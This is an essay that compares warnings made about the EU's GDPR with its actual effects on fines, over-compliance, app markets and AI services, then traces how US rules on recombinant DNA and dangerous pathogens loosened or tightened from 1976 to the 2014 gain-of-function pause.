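The American draft on hacking tools never took effect, so its critics could only estimate the harm it would have done. The GDPR is a better test. The EU adopted it in April 2016, allowed two years for preparation, and began to apply it on 25 May 2018 without changing the wording. Its main duties and maximum fines have stayed the same since, so if a warning from 2017 turned out to be wrong, a later amendment cannot be the reason.

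Most of the warnings concerned fines. Regulators have since imposed about €7.1 billion in fines, mostly on a few very large companies. Small organisations seem to have suffered less often from fines than from somebody giving up something the law allowed because they expected a fine.

### What people expected in 2016 to 2018

The largest forecast came from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards. In October 2016 it said British businesses could face £122 billion in fines for data breaches in 2018, including £52 billion for small and medium-sized firms. The calculation applied the new maximum penalties to the breaches of 2015. It also assumed that British firms had paid £1.4 billion in fines in 2015, far more than the regulator had ever collected.

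In April 2017 NCC Group, a security consultancy, took the fines that the UK regulator, the ICO, had imposed in 2016 for data breaches and similar failures and scaled them up to the GDPR's maximum. The total would have risen from about £880,000 to £69 million, or 79 times as much. Most of the £69 million came from the telecoms firm TalkTalk, whose £400,000 fine would have been £59 million. The method assumes that a regulator allowed to impose much larger fines will do so.

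Some smaller fears circulated without a named source. Ropes & Gray also record the belief that organisations would have to report every data breach. People worried too that the law would forbid Christmas cards and photographs of children at school events, but its text gave little support to either fear. It exempts purely personal or household activity, and its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples, so a family's card list was never covered. A company sending cards to customers can usually rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the law's grounds for using data without consent.

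The ICO answered with a series of blog posts. Cazalet's *8 GDPR Myths Busted* condensed about 7,000 words of these posts, published over nine months, into eight myths. The first was that massive fines were the biggest threat. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, was still countering that myth three weeks before the law applied, when she told a London conference that the maximum fine would not be the default punishment, according to TechCentral.ie's *UK ICO dispels GDPR myths* (2018).

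Three warnings from named authors concerned technology more broadly. In January 2018 Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science, wrote on Twitter that the law would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". Deep learning is the method behind most modern AI. In March 2018 Wallace and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation predicted in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* that the GDPR would hold back European AI, partly by making firms review automated decisions by hand. The center later published the €30 billion estimate for the AI Act. In April 2018 Downes argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that the law threatened the internet's "grand bargain", in which people get free services in exchange for information about themselves.

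### Who paid the fines

The ICO imposed no fines under the GDPR in the law's first eighteen months. Mishcon de Reya's *ICO has issued only 3 notices of intent to serve GDPR fines* (2019) contrasts this with 124 fines elsewhere in Europe, including 21 in Spain and 15 in Germany. Two of the ICO's three notices went to British Airways and the hotel group Marriott, proposing fines of £183 million and £99 million. In October 2020 the ICO reduced these to £20 million and £18.4 million after hearing the companies' arguments and considering the effect of the pandemic.

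By January 2026 fines across Europe had passed €7.1 billion, while the British total was £65 million, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. NCC Group had suggested that British fines might come to £69 million in a single year. The PCI council's figure for 2018 alone was nearly 1,900 times the British total for the whole period. Denham's forecast was much more accurate, although the ICO's critics regard the same numbers as proof that it is too timid.

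The European total is large because it includes fines on a few very large companies. A company that operates across the EU normally answers to the regulator of the country where it has its main European office, and many American technology firms chose Ireland. According to DLA Piper's yearly survey (2025), Ireland had imposed €3.5 billion of the €5.88 billion in fines reported by January 2025. Luxembourg came second with €746 million, nearly all of it from one fine on Amazon. Together, the two countries account for about 72% of the total. In 2025, one Irish fine on TikTok made up almost half of that year's fines.

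Headline totals also include money that companies may never pay. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the Amazon fine, about a tenth of the €7.1 billion. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) explains that the court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The regulator may decide the case again. The group noyb, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies, since most are under appeal. Noyb chose a striking number, but such appeals do take years.

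Fines are rare for everybody else. Between 2018 and 2023, only 1.3% of GDPR cases across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) ended in a fine, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. That is about one fine for every 1,600 cases, an even lower rate than in Britain under the old law.

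Small bodies have nevertheless paid some fines, and a few look harsh:

- The first British fine, in December 2019, was £275,000 for a London pharmacy that had left patients' papers in unlocked containers. A tribunal cut it to £92,000 because the regulator had greatly overestimated the number of documents.
- The Hamburg regulator fined a small shipping business €5,000 for lacking a written contract with a Spanish supplier. The business had itself asked a German regulator what to do about the missing contract. Hamburg later withdrew the fine.
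- Spain's regulator has fined many private householders, often a few hundred or a few thousand euros, because their security cameras also filmed the street or a neighbour's property.

The Spanish cases fit the idea that officials will apply a data law to trivial matters, though the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, under the previous law, that a home camera covering a public street is not a household matter. The closest case to a ruined sports club is the €525,000 fine on the Dutch tennis federation in 2020 for selling members' details to sponsors. The federation is a national body rather than a village club, and it contested the decision. In 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the Dutch regulator's view that a purely commercial interest could never count as legitimate.

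Website owners also faced claims from private lawyers. In January 2022 a Munich court awarded €100 to a man because a website he visited had loaded a font from Google's servers, which passed his IP address to Google. Later that year thousands of German website owners received letters demanding €170 for the same practice. Berlin prosecutors suspected that the senders had used software to visit the sites and manufacture the claims, and in December 2022 police searched the premises of a lawyer and his client. By then about 2,000 people had paid. German critics had warned in 2018 of a wave of legal letters against small businesses. These letters came four years later, and the sums were too small to bankrupt the recipients.

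### Doorbells, wish lists and blocked newspapers

In autumn 2018, Vienna's public housing company, Wiener Wohnen, announced that it would replace the tenants' names on the doorbells of all its buildings with flat numbers. *Europe’s privacy laws are now so tough* (2018), a news report from Berlin, said that the company would remove 220,000 name tags by the end of the year and that officials feared a fine.

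The project began when one tenant complained about the name on his bell. According to ÖVI's *FAQs zum Thema „Namensschilder bei Klingelanlagen und Datenschutz*, guidance from Austria's property industry association, the housing company then relied on a legal opinion from a department of the city government. Austria's data protection authority had made no decision, and other landlords did not have to follow the city's view.

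The idea spread to Germany, where the largest association of property owners took the matter to the country's biggest tabloid and called on the federal government to step in. On 18 October the Bavarian regulator, the Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht, published *Klingelschild und Datenschutz* (2018), which calls the plans senseless. The European Commission said that the GDPR did not apply, according to *Data protection and doorbell labels*, a post by Proliance, a company that sells data protection services. The law covers automated processing and organised files, and a name tag on a wall is neither. Even if printing the tags from a computerised list of tenants brought them under the law, helping visitors and postmen find the right door is an ordinary legitimate interest, and a tenant who objects can ask for the tag to come down.

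The GDPR did not require Vienna's decision, but its maximum fine helped cause it. Nobody at Wiener Wohnen had to believe that a €20 million fine was likely, because a legal department could be blamed for a fine if it advised doing nothing, but not for advising unnecessary caution.

Other cases involved the photographs and Christmas traditions from the rumours. In the summer of 2018, a Catholic nursery in Dormagen, in western Germany, gave departing children albums in which staff had blacked out the other children's faces. That November, the Bavarian town of Roth stopped letting children hang wish lists on a tree at the Christmas market because the lists carried names and addresses. A radio station helped to bring the custom back with a consent form. No regulator had ordered either change. The nursery could have asked parents for permission, and the consent form was an easy way for the town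 to keep its custom lawfully.

Organisations also told regulators more than they needed to. Three months after the law began to apply, the ICO was getting 500 calls a week about data breaches, and a third were unnecessary or did not meet the threshold for a breach, according to ITPro's *Companies “over-reporting” data breaches as ICO takes 500 calls per week*. Organisations don't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Each unnecessary call takes little time, but the callers evidently believed the myth that the ICO had spent months rebutting. European regulators now receive an average of 443 breach reports a day, but an increase in hacking may explain the rise just as well as caution.

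American newspapers made the most visible withdrawal. On 25 May 2018 the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and many local papers began blocking visitors from Europe. That August Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in Europe, including about a third of the country's 100 largest newspapers. Some kept the block for years.

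The law did not require this either. It applies to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and a website does not count as offering services merely because Europeans can open it. A paper in Iowa that tracked its European visitors for advertising may well have been covered, but it could have turned off the tracking. *USA Today* built a separate European version of its site without tracking, which also loaded much faster. *The New York Times* stopped using automated advertising exchanges in Europe, and its advertising revenue there kept growing.

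Those are large papers with enough engineers for the work. For a local paper with a few hundred European readers a month, a second version of the site would have cost more than those readers brought in. Its European readers lost access partly because of over-compliance and partly because of that cost.

A few services did leave. The reading app Instapaper shut out European users for more than two months before returning. The makers of *Super Monday Night Combat*, an online game, shut it down and blamed the cost of meeting the new rules. The large platforms stayed. Meta came closest to leaving in February 2022, when it warned investors that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe without a new agreement on sending data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. In July, before the order's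 deadline, the Commission approved a new data-transfer agreement.

### What economists measured

Several groups of economists have tried to measure how much activity the law discouraged overall, including products that nobody launched.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the vanished apps had few users, so their loss mattered little by itself. The paper treats the apps that were never released as the greater loss. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some future successes. The paper's model implies that the law reduced the benefit people get from apps by about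 a third in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

The comparison is the weak point, because developers everywhere sell to Europeans through the same store, which leaves no group of apps that the law clearly didn't affect. The estimates therefore depend heavily on timing. Google was also removing poor apps in those years. In August 2018 it began requiring new apps to target a recent version of Android, which would have discouraged some developers at about the same time as the GDPR. The abrupt exit of apps in the quarter when the law took effect is good evidence that it drove many of them out. The long-run figure of a third is less secure, because it also depends on the model.

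In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared funding for young technology firms in the EU with funding for similar firms in the United States before and after May 2018. In the first version, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6%. They roughly estimated that this could lead to the loss of about 3,600 to 30,000 jobs a year.

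That version covered only about four months under the new law. American venture funding was also booming in 2018, so European firms could have fallen behind American ones without raising less than before. In a later paper, the same economists found a larger drop when the investor was far from the firm. Distant investors know less about how a start-up handles data, so uncertainty fits this result better than actual compliance costs do.

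*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) provides the clearest sign of temporary caution. The study covers more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside suppliers whose code they load to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. One week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

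By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may plausibly have cut back because they expected early fines, then relaxed when few came. If so, their caution depended on what they thought regulators would do, as in the doorbell case. The rebound also weakens the common claim that the GDPR gave Google lasting dominance of the web, at least outside advertising.

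*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) found a lasting effect in seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider, which rents storage and processing power to other firms. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American ones. The paper estimates that the law acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data.

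It is unclear how much of this counts as harm. The GDPR says organisations should keep no more personal data than they need, so some of the 26% drop is what the law intended. The records, which come from a single provider, don't show whether a firm was right to delete a customer list or could lawfully have used it. A 20% rise in the cost of data also raises total costs by much less than 20%, since data is a small part of most firms' expenses. Politicians have used the number with less care. According to PPC Land, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised data costs for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

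Two other papers show how hard the effects are to measure. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that recorded page views and online sales from European users both fell by about 12% at 1,084 firms that used the same web analytics software. But visitors who refuse tracking also drop out of the records, so part of the fall reflects missing data rather than lost visits or sales. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that a company serving online travel sites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the law began to apply. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, and advertisers valued them more, which made up for some of the lost revenue. This suggests that a noticeable minority of people used the choice the law gave them, a benefit that a count of lost apps and deals would leave out.

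Together, the studies support the critics who predicted economic harm more than those who predicted ruinous fines. But the critics rarely gave figures that can be compared with these results, and the best-known estimates of harm came after the law took effect.

### Orders to stop, and the case of ChatGPT

The GDPR affected AI mainly through regulators' power to order a company to stop using personal data during an investigation. Few of the early warnings discussed this power. Such an order takes effect immediately, whereas court proceedings may delay a fine for years.

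On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order forbidding OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. On 11 April the Garante suspended its order and listed conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training, and added an age check. ChatGPT was available again before the end of April, after an absence of about four weeks.

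The penalty came later and was overturned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period.

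On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the case belonged to another country's regulator. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the board of European data protection regulators, under which a case can pass to another regulator until the final decision is made. The Garante should therefore have sent the file to Dublin, as the other national regulators had done.

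The court did not rule on whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. When the judgment came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, because the court had not yet published its reasons. No other European regulator has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations in 2023.

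Regulators got more from companies through pressure than through fines. Meta agreed in June 2024 to postpone training AI on Europeans' public posts, and went ahead nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A Cross-Border Data Forum writer thinks these interventions improved the products. The delay could still have been a loss for people who wanted Meta's AI in 2024.

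Domingos's claim failed more plainly. Companies throughout Europe use deep learning, and the rule on explanations is narrower than he said. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of her automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data. She was not necessarily entitled to the formula, and the formula alone would not have been enough. This duty does burden firms that use opaque models to judge people, but Domingos greatly exaggerated its effect.

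### Scores

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| British firms could pay £122 billion in fines in 2018 (PCI council, 2016) | Did not come true | The ICO imposed no GDPR fine in 2018 |
| Fines would rise 79-fold (NCC Group, 2017) | Did not come true | The total since 2018 is below the figure for one year |
| Cleaners and gardeners would go out of business (rumour, 2017) | Did not come true | Fines on small bodies are rare and usually modest |
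| Dentists could not ring patients; Christmas cards would be illegal (rumours) | Did not come true | The law allowed both from the start |
| Photographs of children would be illegal (rumour) | Came true by another route, in isolated cases | A nursery censored its own albums without an order |
| Small German businesses would face a wave of legal letters (2018) | Came true, late and at low cost | Letters about Google's typefaces, 2022 |
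| Deep learning would be illegal (Domingos, 2018) | Did not come true | Courts require an explanation of some decisions |
| The law would hold back European AI (Wallace and Castro, 2018) | Cannot be tested | Delays are on record, but nobody knows how European AI would have grown otherwise |
| Free services in return for data would end (Downes, 2018) | Did not come true | Meta began selling an ad-free version in 2023 but kept the free one |
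| Online services would leave Europe | Came true on a small scale | Over 1,000 American news sites and some small services left; the platforms stayed |
| Facebook and Instagram might leave (Meta, 2022) | Averted after the rule was changed | The Commission approved new terms for data transfers |
| Maximum fines would not be the norm (Denham, 2017) | Came true | The ICO's largest fine in the early years was a ninth of what it first proposed |

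Most of the table's predictions about fines and bans, which concern what officials would do, failed. Critics did better at predicting what businesses would do, but few of them predicted over-compliance. Warnings about fines made over-compliance worse, because the Vienna housing company was reacting to the same maximum penalty that the consultants had been advertising.

### Attempts to narrow the law

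The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, although the law's supporters could argue that such mistakes fade as people learn the rules. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would also amend the rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission says the package will save €5 billion by 2029. That is also a claim about costs, and nobody can test it yet.

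The most important proposal concerned the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to establish that information is not necessarily personal for an organisation just because somebody else could use it to identify the individual. For example, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to a laboratory that had no key, the laboratory could more easily treat the records as outside the GDPR. Supporters said the change followed a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, replied that it went further than the judgment and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

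The member states sided with him. In October 2026 their ministers agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data, White reported for the International Association of Privacy Professionals in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The ministers did accept some looser rules. Organisations could more easily refuse excessive requests for data, and some low-risk organisations would have fewer duties to inform people. Companies developing AI could use sensitive data, such as health information, with certain safeguards. Websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure audiences or protect a device, so Europeans would see fewer cookie banners, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

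Both sides are unhappy with the result. noyb's *KI* (2026) describes a leaked draft of the AI provisions as the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the package deregulation sold as simplification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the member states for removing changes from the law's binding text and putting longer explanations in its preamble. That would leave more decisions to the regulators whose strict readings, in the blog's view, made reform necessary.

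This last complaint matters for over-compliance because a plain sentence saying what a company may do would help a housing company that misread the GDPR in 2018 much more than a longer preamble that its lawyers must interpret. Omnibus IV, a separate package, is closer to what small organisations need. In 2025 the Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use personal data, unless the use is likely to be high-risk. The European Parliament voted on that package in November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

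The AI half of the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026, but the GDPR half has not passed. Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the member states, and as of October it had not done so. The definition that determines what the GDPR covers is still the one the EU adopted in 2016, more than eight years after the law began to apply. The United States took about as long to drop most of its encryption controls.

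## Biosafety rules and whether restrictions loosen or tighten

American rules on biological research have changed many times, in both directions, so they show more about whether technology rules tend to grow than the GDPR, whose main duties the EU has left alone since 2016. NIH issued strict rules on recombinant DNA in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by 1982. The rules on dangerous pathogens have mostly become stricter since 2001, and in July 2026 the government banned federal money for a class of experiments that officials had previously only reviewed.

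Many predictions that regulation will grow describe a ratchet, in which rules tighten after each scare and rarely loosen. The pathogen rules look like a ratchet, unlike the recombinant DNA rules, although both began with fear that something would escape from a laboratory.

### Scientists who asked for rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, worried that the virus's genes might end up in a bacterium of the kind that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He also describes how casual laboratories were in those years. Researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked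 cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a plug of cotton in between.

In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risk. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. A prominent fear was cancer-causing gut bacteria, according to Katja Grace's case study of the meeting. The scientists agreed to resume work under precautions that would increase with the suspected danger of each experiment.

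According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), only two people at the Asilomar conference warned that regulating risks nobody could yet measure might bring police into the laboratory. They were the Nobel laureates James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist.

In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar plan into guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and prohibited a few. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history written for Congress, Johnson (1982) explains that other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines for the researchers they funded, and that most companies chose to comply.

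### Warnings about a federal law

In 1977 four congressional committees held hearings on whether to go further. Some bills would have stopped the research until the government had assessed the risks. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quoted a scientist who thought this was "only the tip of the iceberg" of a campaign to control genetics.

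In May 1977 a chemistry magazine published *Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research*, in which the president of the US National Academy of Sciences made the period's clearest prediction that regulation would keep growing. Handler regarded any law that let officials decide what scientists may investigate as a first step, after which "each step will facilitate the next". He expected at least more bureaucracy, higher costs and slower research, and thought that further steps could shatter science. Yet he had reluctantly concluded that some federal law was inevitable and perhaps desirable. He said many scientists accepted the idea because it might end the public quarrel and stop states and cities from passing harsher laws.

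Other scientists feared a patchwork of local rules. Lederberg (1977) complained to Kennedy in April that the latest version of the bill would no longer override local law, so researchers would face the same debate in every town and never know what they had to do. He suggested that federal law should govern dangers to the whole country and local law special burdens on a particular place. In a March letter, the biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) also warned about local control, but she wanted to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies.

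Lederberg became more pessimistic within weeks. In June he told Fredrickson that the argument over safety was becoming a cover for an ideological campaign for "the social control of science". Later events could not settle that claim, because it concerns other people's motives.

In the same month, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Reason magazine wrongly doubted that such pleas would influence politicians whose constituents had read about monsters crawling out of test tubes. The Senate set Kennedy's bill aside in October 1977. One major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A narrower bill in 1980, which would have made companies notify the government of their work, did not become law either.

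The scientists' lobbying may have stopped the bills, but new evidence was also making the danger look smaller, and the guidelines already covered most of the research. Handler was wrong that a federal law was inevitable, and his prediction of a slide can't be tested because Congress never took the step that was supposed to start it.

The local rules did arrive, but they were mild. In July 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Reason described the result as a ban on P3 research, the second-strictest category, while Time reported that the universities agreed to the council's request for a moratorium while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under standards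 only slightly stricter than NIH's.

Several states and other towns also passed rules. Singer and Lederberg were right to predict more than one set of rules, but there is little sign that the variation did much damage. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology firms.

### How NIH relaxed its guidelines

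Johnson's history gives the dates on which NIH loosened the rules.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | A revised version relaxes the 1976 rules and sets up a procedure for amending them |
| January 1980 | Many experiments using K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, need less containment, and many researchers need notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Containment falls for more kinds of host cell, and researchers have less to report |
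| July 1981 | Experiments using K-12 and a few other hosts become exempt |
| April 1982 | Certain experiments still need review by NIH or a local committee, and compliance stays compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

The 1981 exemption mattered most, because about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. By then some of the people who had organised Asilomar wanted to loosen the rules further. In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory.

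NIH could loosen the rules because by 1977 researchers had made billions of bacteria containing foreign genes without harming anyone. Experts in infectious disease had almost all concluded that the E. coli strain K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, could no longer survive in a normal human gut. Under the strictest containment, NIH researchers also put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

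Revising the guidelines still took longer than it needed to. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, thinks the main mistake in 1976 was to leave out any procedure for revision, so that a proposal to change the guidelines could look like an attempt to break them. The close interest of the health secretary, Joseph Califano, may also have slowed the process. The revision passed in December 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

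Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. He sat on the committee and admired it, so critics might put the figure higher. Fredrickson was less comfortable, writing in the same book that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so "hobbled determination of the actual risks". A restriction can stay in force because it prevents people from collecting evidence about the danger.

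NIH did punish one scientist severely. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH took action on his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years. But few critics of the guidelines would have defended an unapproved experiment on people.

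By about 1982, the advisory committee had nearly finished the job that the scientists at Asilomar had given it, and over the next few years it began reviewing experiments that put genes into human patients. A prediction in 1976 that the committee would outlive its original task would have come true. But the new task was arguably more dangerous than the old one, and NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials in 2019.

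### A German factory without a rule

The American firm Eli Lilly won approval in 1982 to sell human insulin made with engineered bacteria. The German chemical and pharmaceutical company Hoechst wanted to make insulin in a similar way near Frankfurt, in three stages. It had permission for the second stage, part of a $40 million project, when several hundred citizens formally protested. The state administrator's office then reversed itself and ordered a delay to study a 20-page objection from an environmental group. Williams reports in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* that Hoechst's chairman called this "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

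West Germany had safety guidelines for genetic work in the 1980s but no binding law on factories that used gene technology. In November 1989, a court in the state of Hesse ruled for a group of citizens and ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court held that "plants using genetic technology may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the technology.

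Parliament passed a Genetic Engineering Act in June 1990, largely because of the dispute. Scientists campaigned against the law in the name of free research, and a revised Act in 1993 simplified the procedures for less risky work. Hoechst's plant began production only in the late 1990s, about fifteen years after Lilly's insulin won approval. The lack of a law explains the court's order but not all of the delay, since the plant stayed idle for years after the Act passed.

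In 1977, American scientists feared a law that would license their laboratories. Hoechst was stuck because it had no statute to rely on, so any opponent could ask a judge to decide whether the technology was legal. This complicates a simple prediction of overreach, in which fewer rules always mean less obstruction. The comparison is limited, though, because Hoechst was building a factory, not doing laboratory research, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration already had the authority to approve or reject the insulin itself.

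### Pathogens after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and senators, and five people died. A 1996 law already required laboratories to register before transferring certain dangerous germs and toxins, which officials call select agents. After the attacks, Congress tightened the rules considerably. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime for convicted felons, most citizens of countries the government listed as sponsors of terrorism, and several other groups to possess select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory that kept select agents to register, and everyone with access to them to pass an FBI check.

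The fear had effects before these laws did. In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection after the FBI said it had no objection. The samples might have helped investigators trace the spores in the letters.

Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to investigate. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials but later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. In December 2003 a jury cleared him of lying to the FBI and of most of the other charges about plague, but convicted him on 47 counts, 44 over money from research contracts and 3 over a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania with a misleading label and without an export licence. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

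Police had now come into a laboratory, 28 years after Watson and Lederberg's warning. Their warning was about risks that nobody could measure, whereas plague has killed millions of people. Prosecutors won the case under fraud and export laws, and the NIH guidelines played no part in it. A critic who had predicted in 2002 that the select-agent rules would put a scientist in prison would therefore have correctly predicted the imprisonment but not the laws that led to it. Colleagues also had good reason to be frightened, since Butler had reported the missing vials himself.

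Many microbiologists expected the rules to drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010) by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002. The number of papers per year rose, as did the number of researchers writing them, and newcomers kept entering the field. American and foreign scientists collaborated more on Ebola but less on some kinds of anthrax research. However, research became less efficient, with each million dollars of funding producing between a half and a fifth as many papers as before.

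The rules probably caused some of that drop, since registration, guards and training cost money. But the government had greatly increased the field's funding after the attacks, and output normally grows more slowly than a budget that suddenly multiplies. The growth in output shows that the rules did not outweigh the new funding, but it doesn't show how many papers the field would have produced with that funding and without the rules.

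The select-agent rules have loosened as well as tightened. In 2012 officials created a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents but also dropped several other agents from the list, including the fungi that cause valley fever. The basic system of registration and FBI checks, which rests on statutes, is still in place, and the July 2026 policy did not change it.

### Gain-of-function research, from review to ban

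Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen a new ability, such as spreading more easily. Researchers do them to learn which wild viruses might start a pandemic and how to prepare vaccines. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy on research that others could misuse. It required federal agencies to identify seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed agents and reduce their risks.

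In the summer of 2014, American federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause. The funding decision followed directly from the accidents, according to The Scientist's *dual-use research*.

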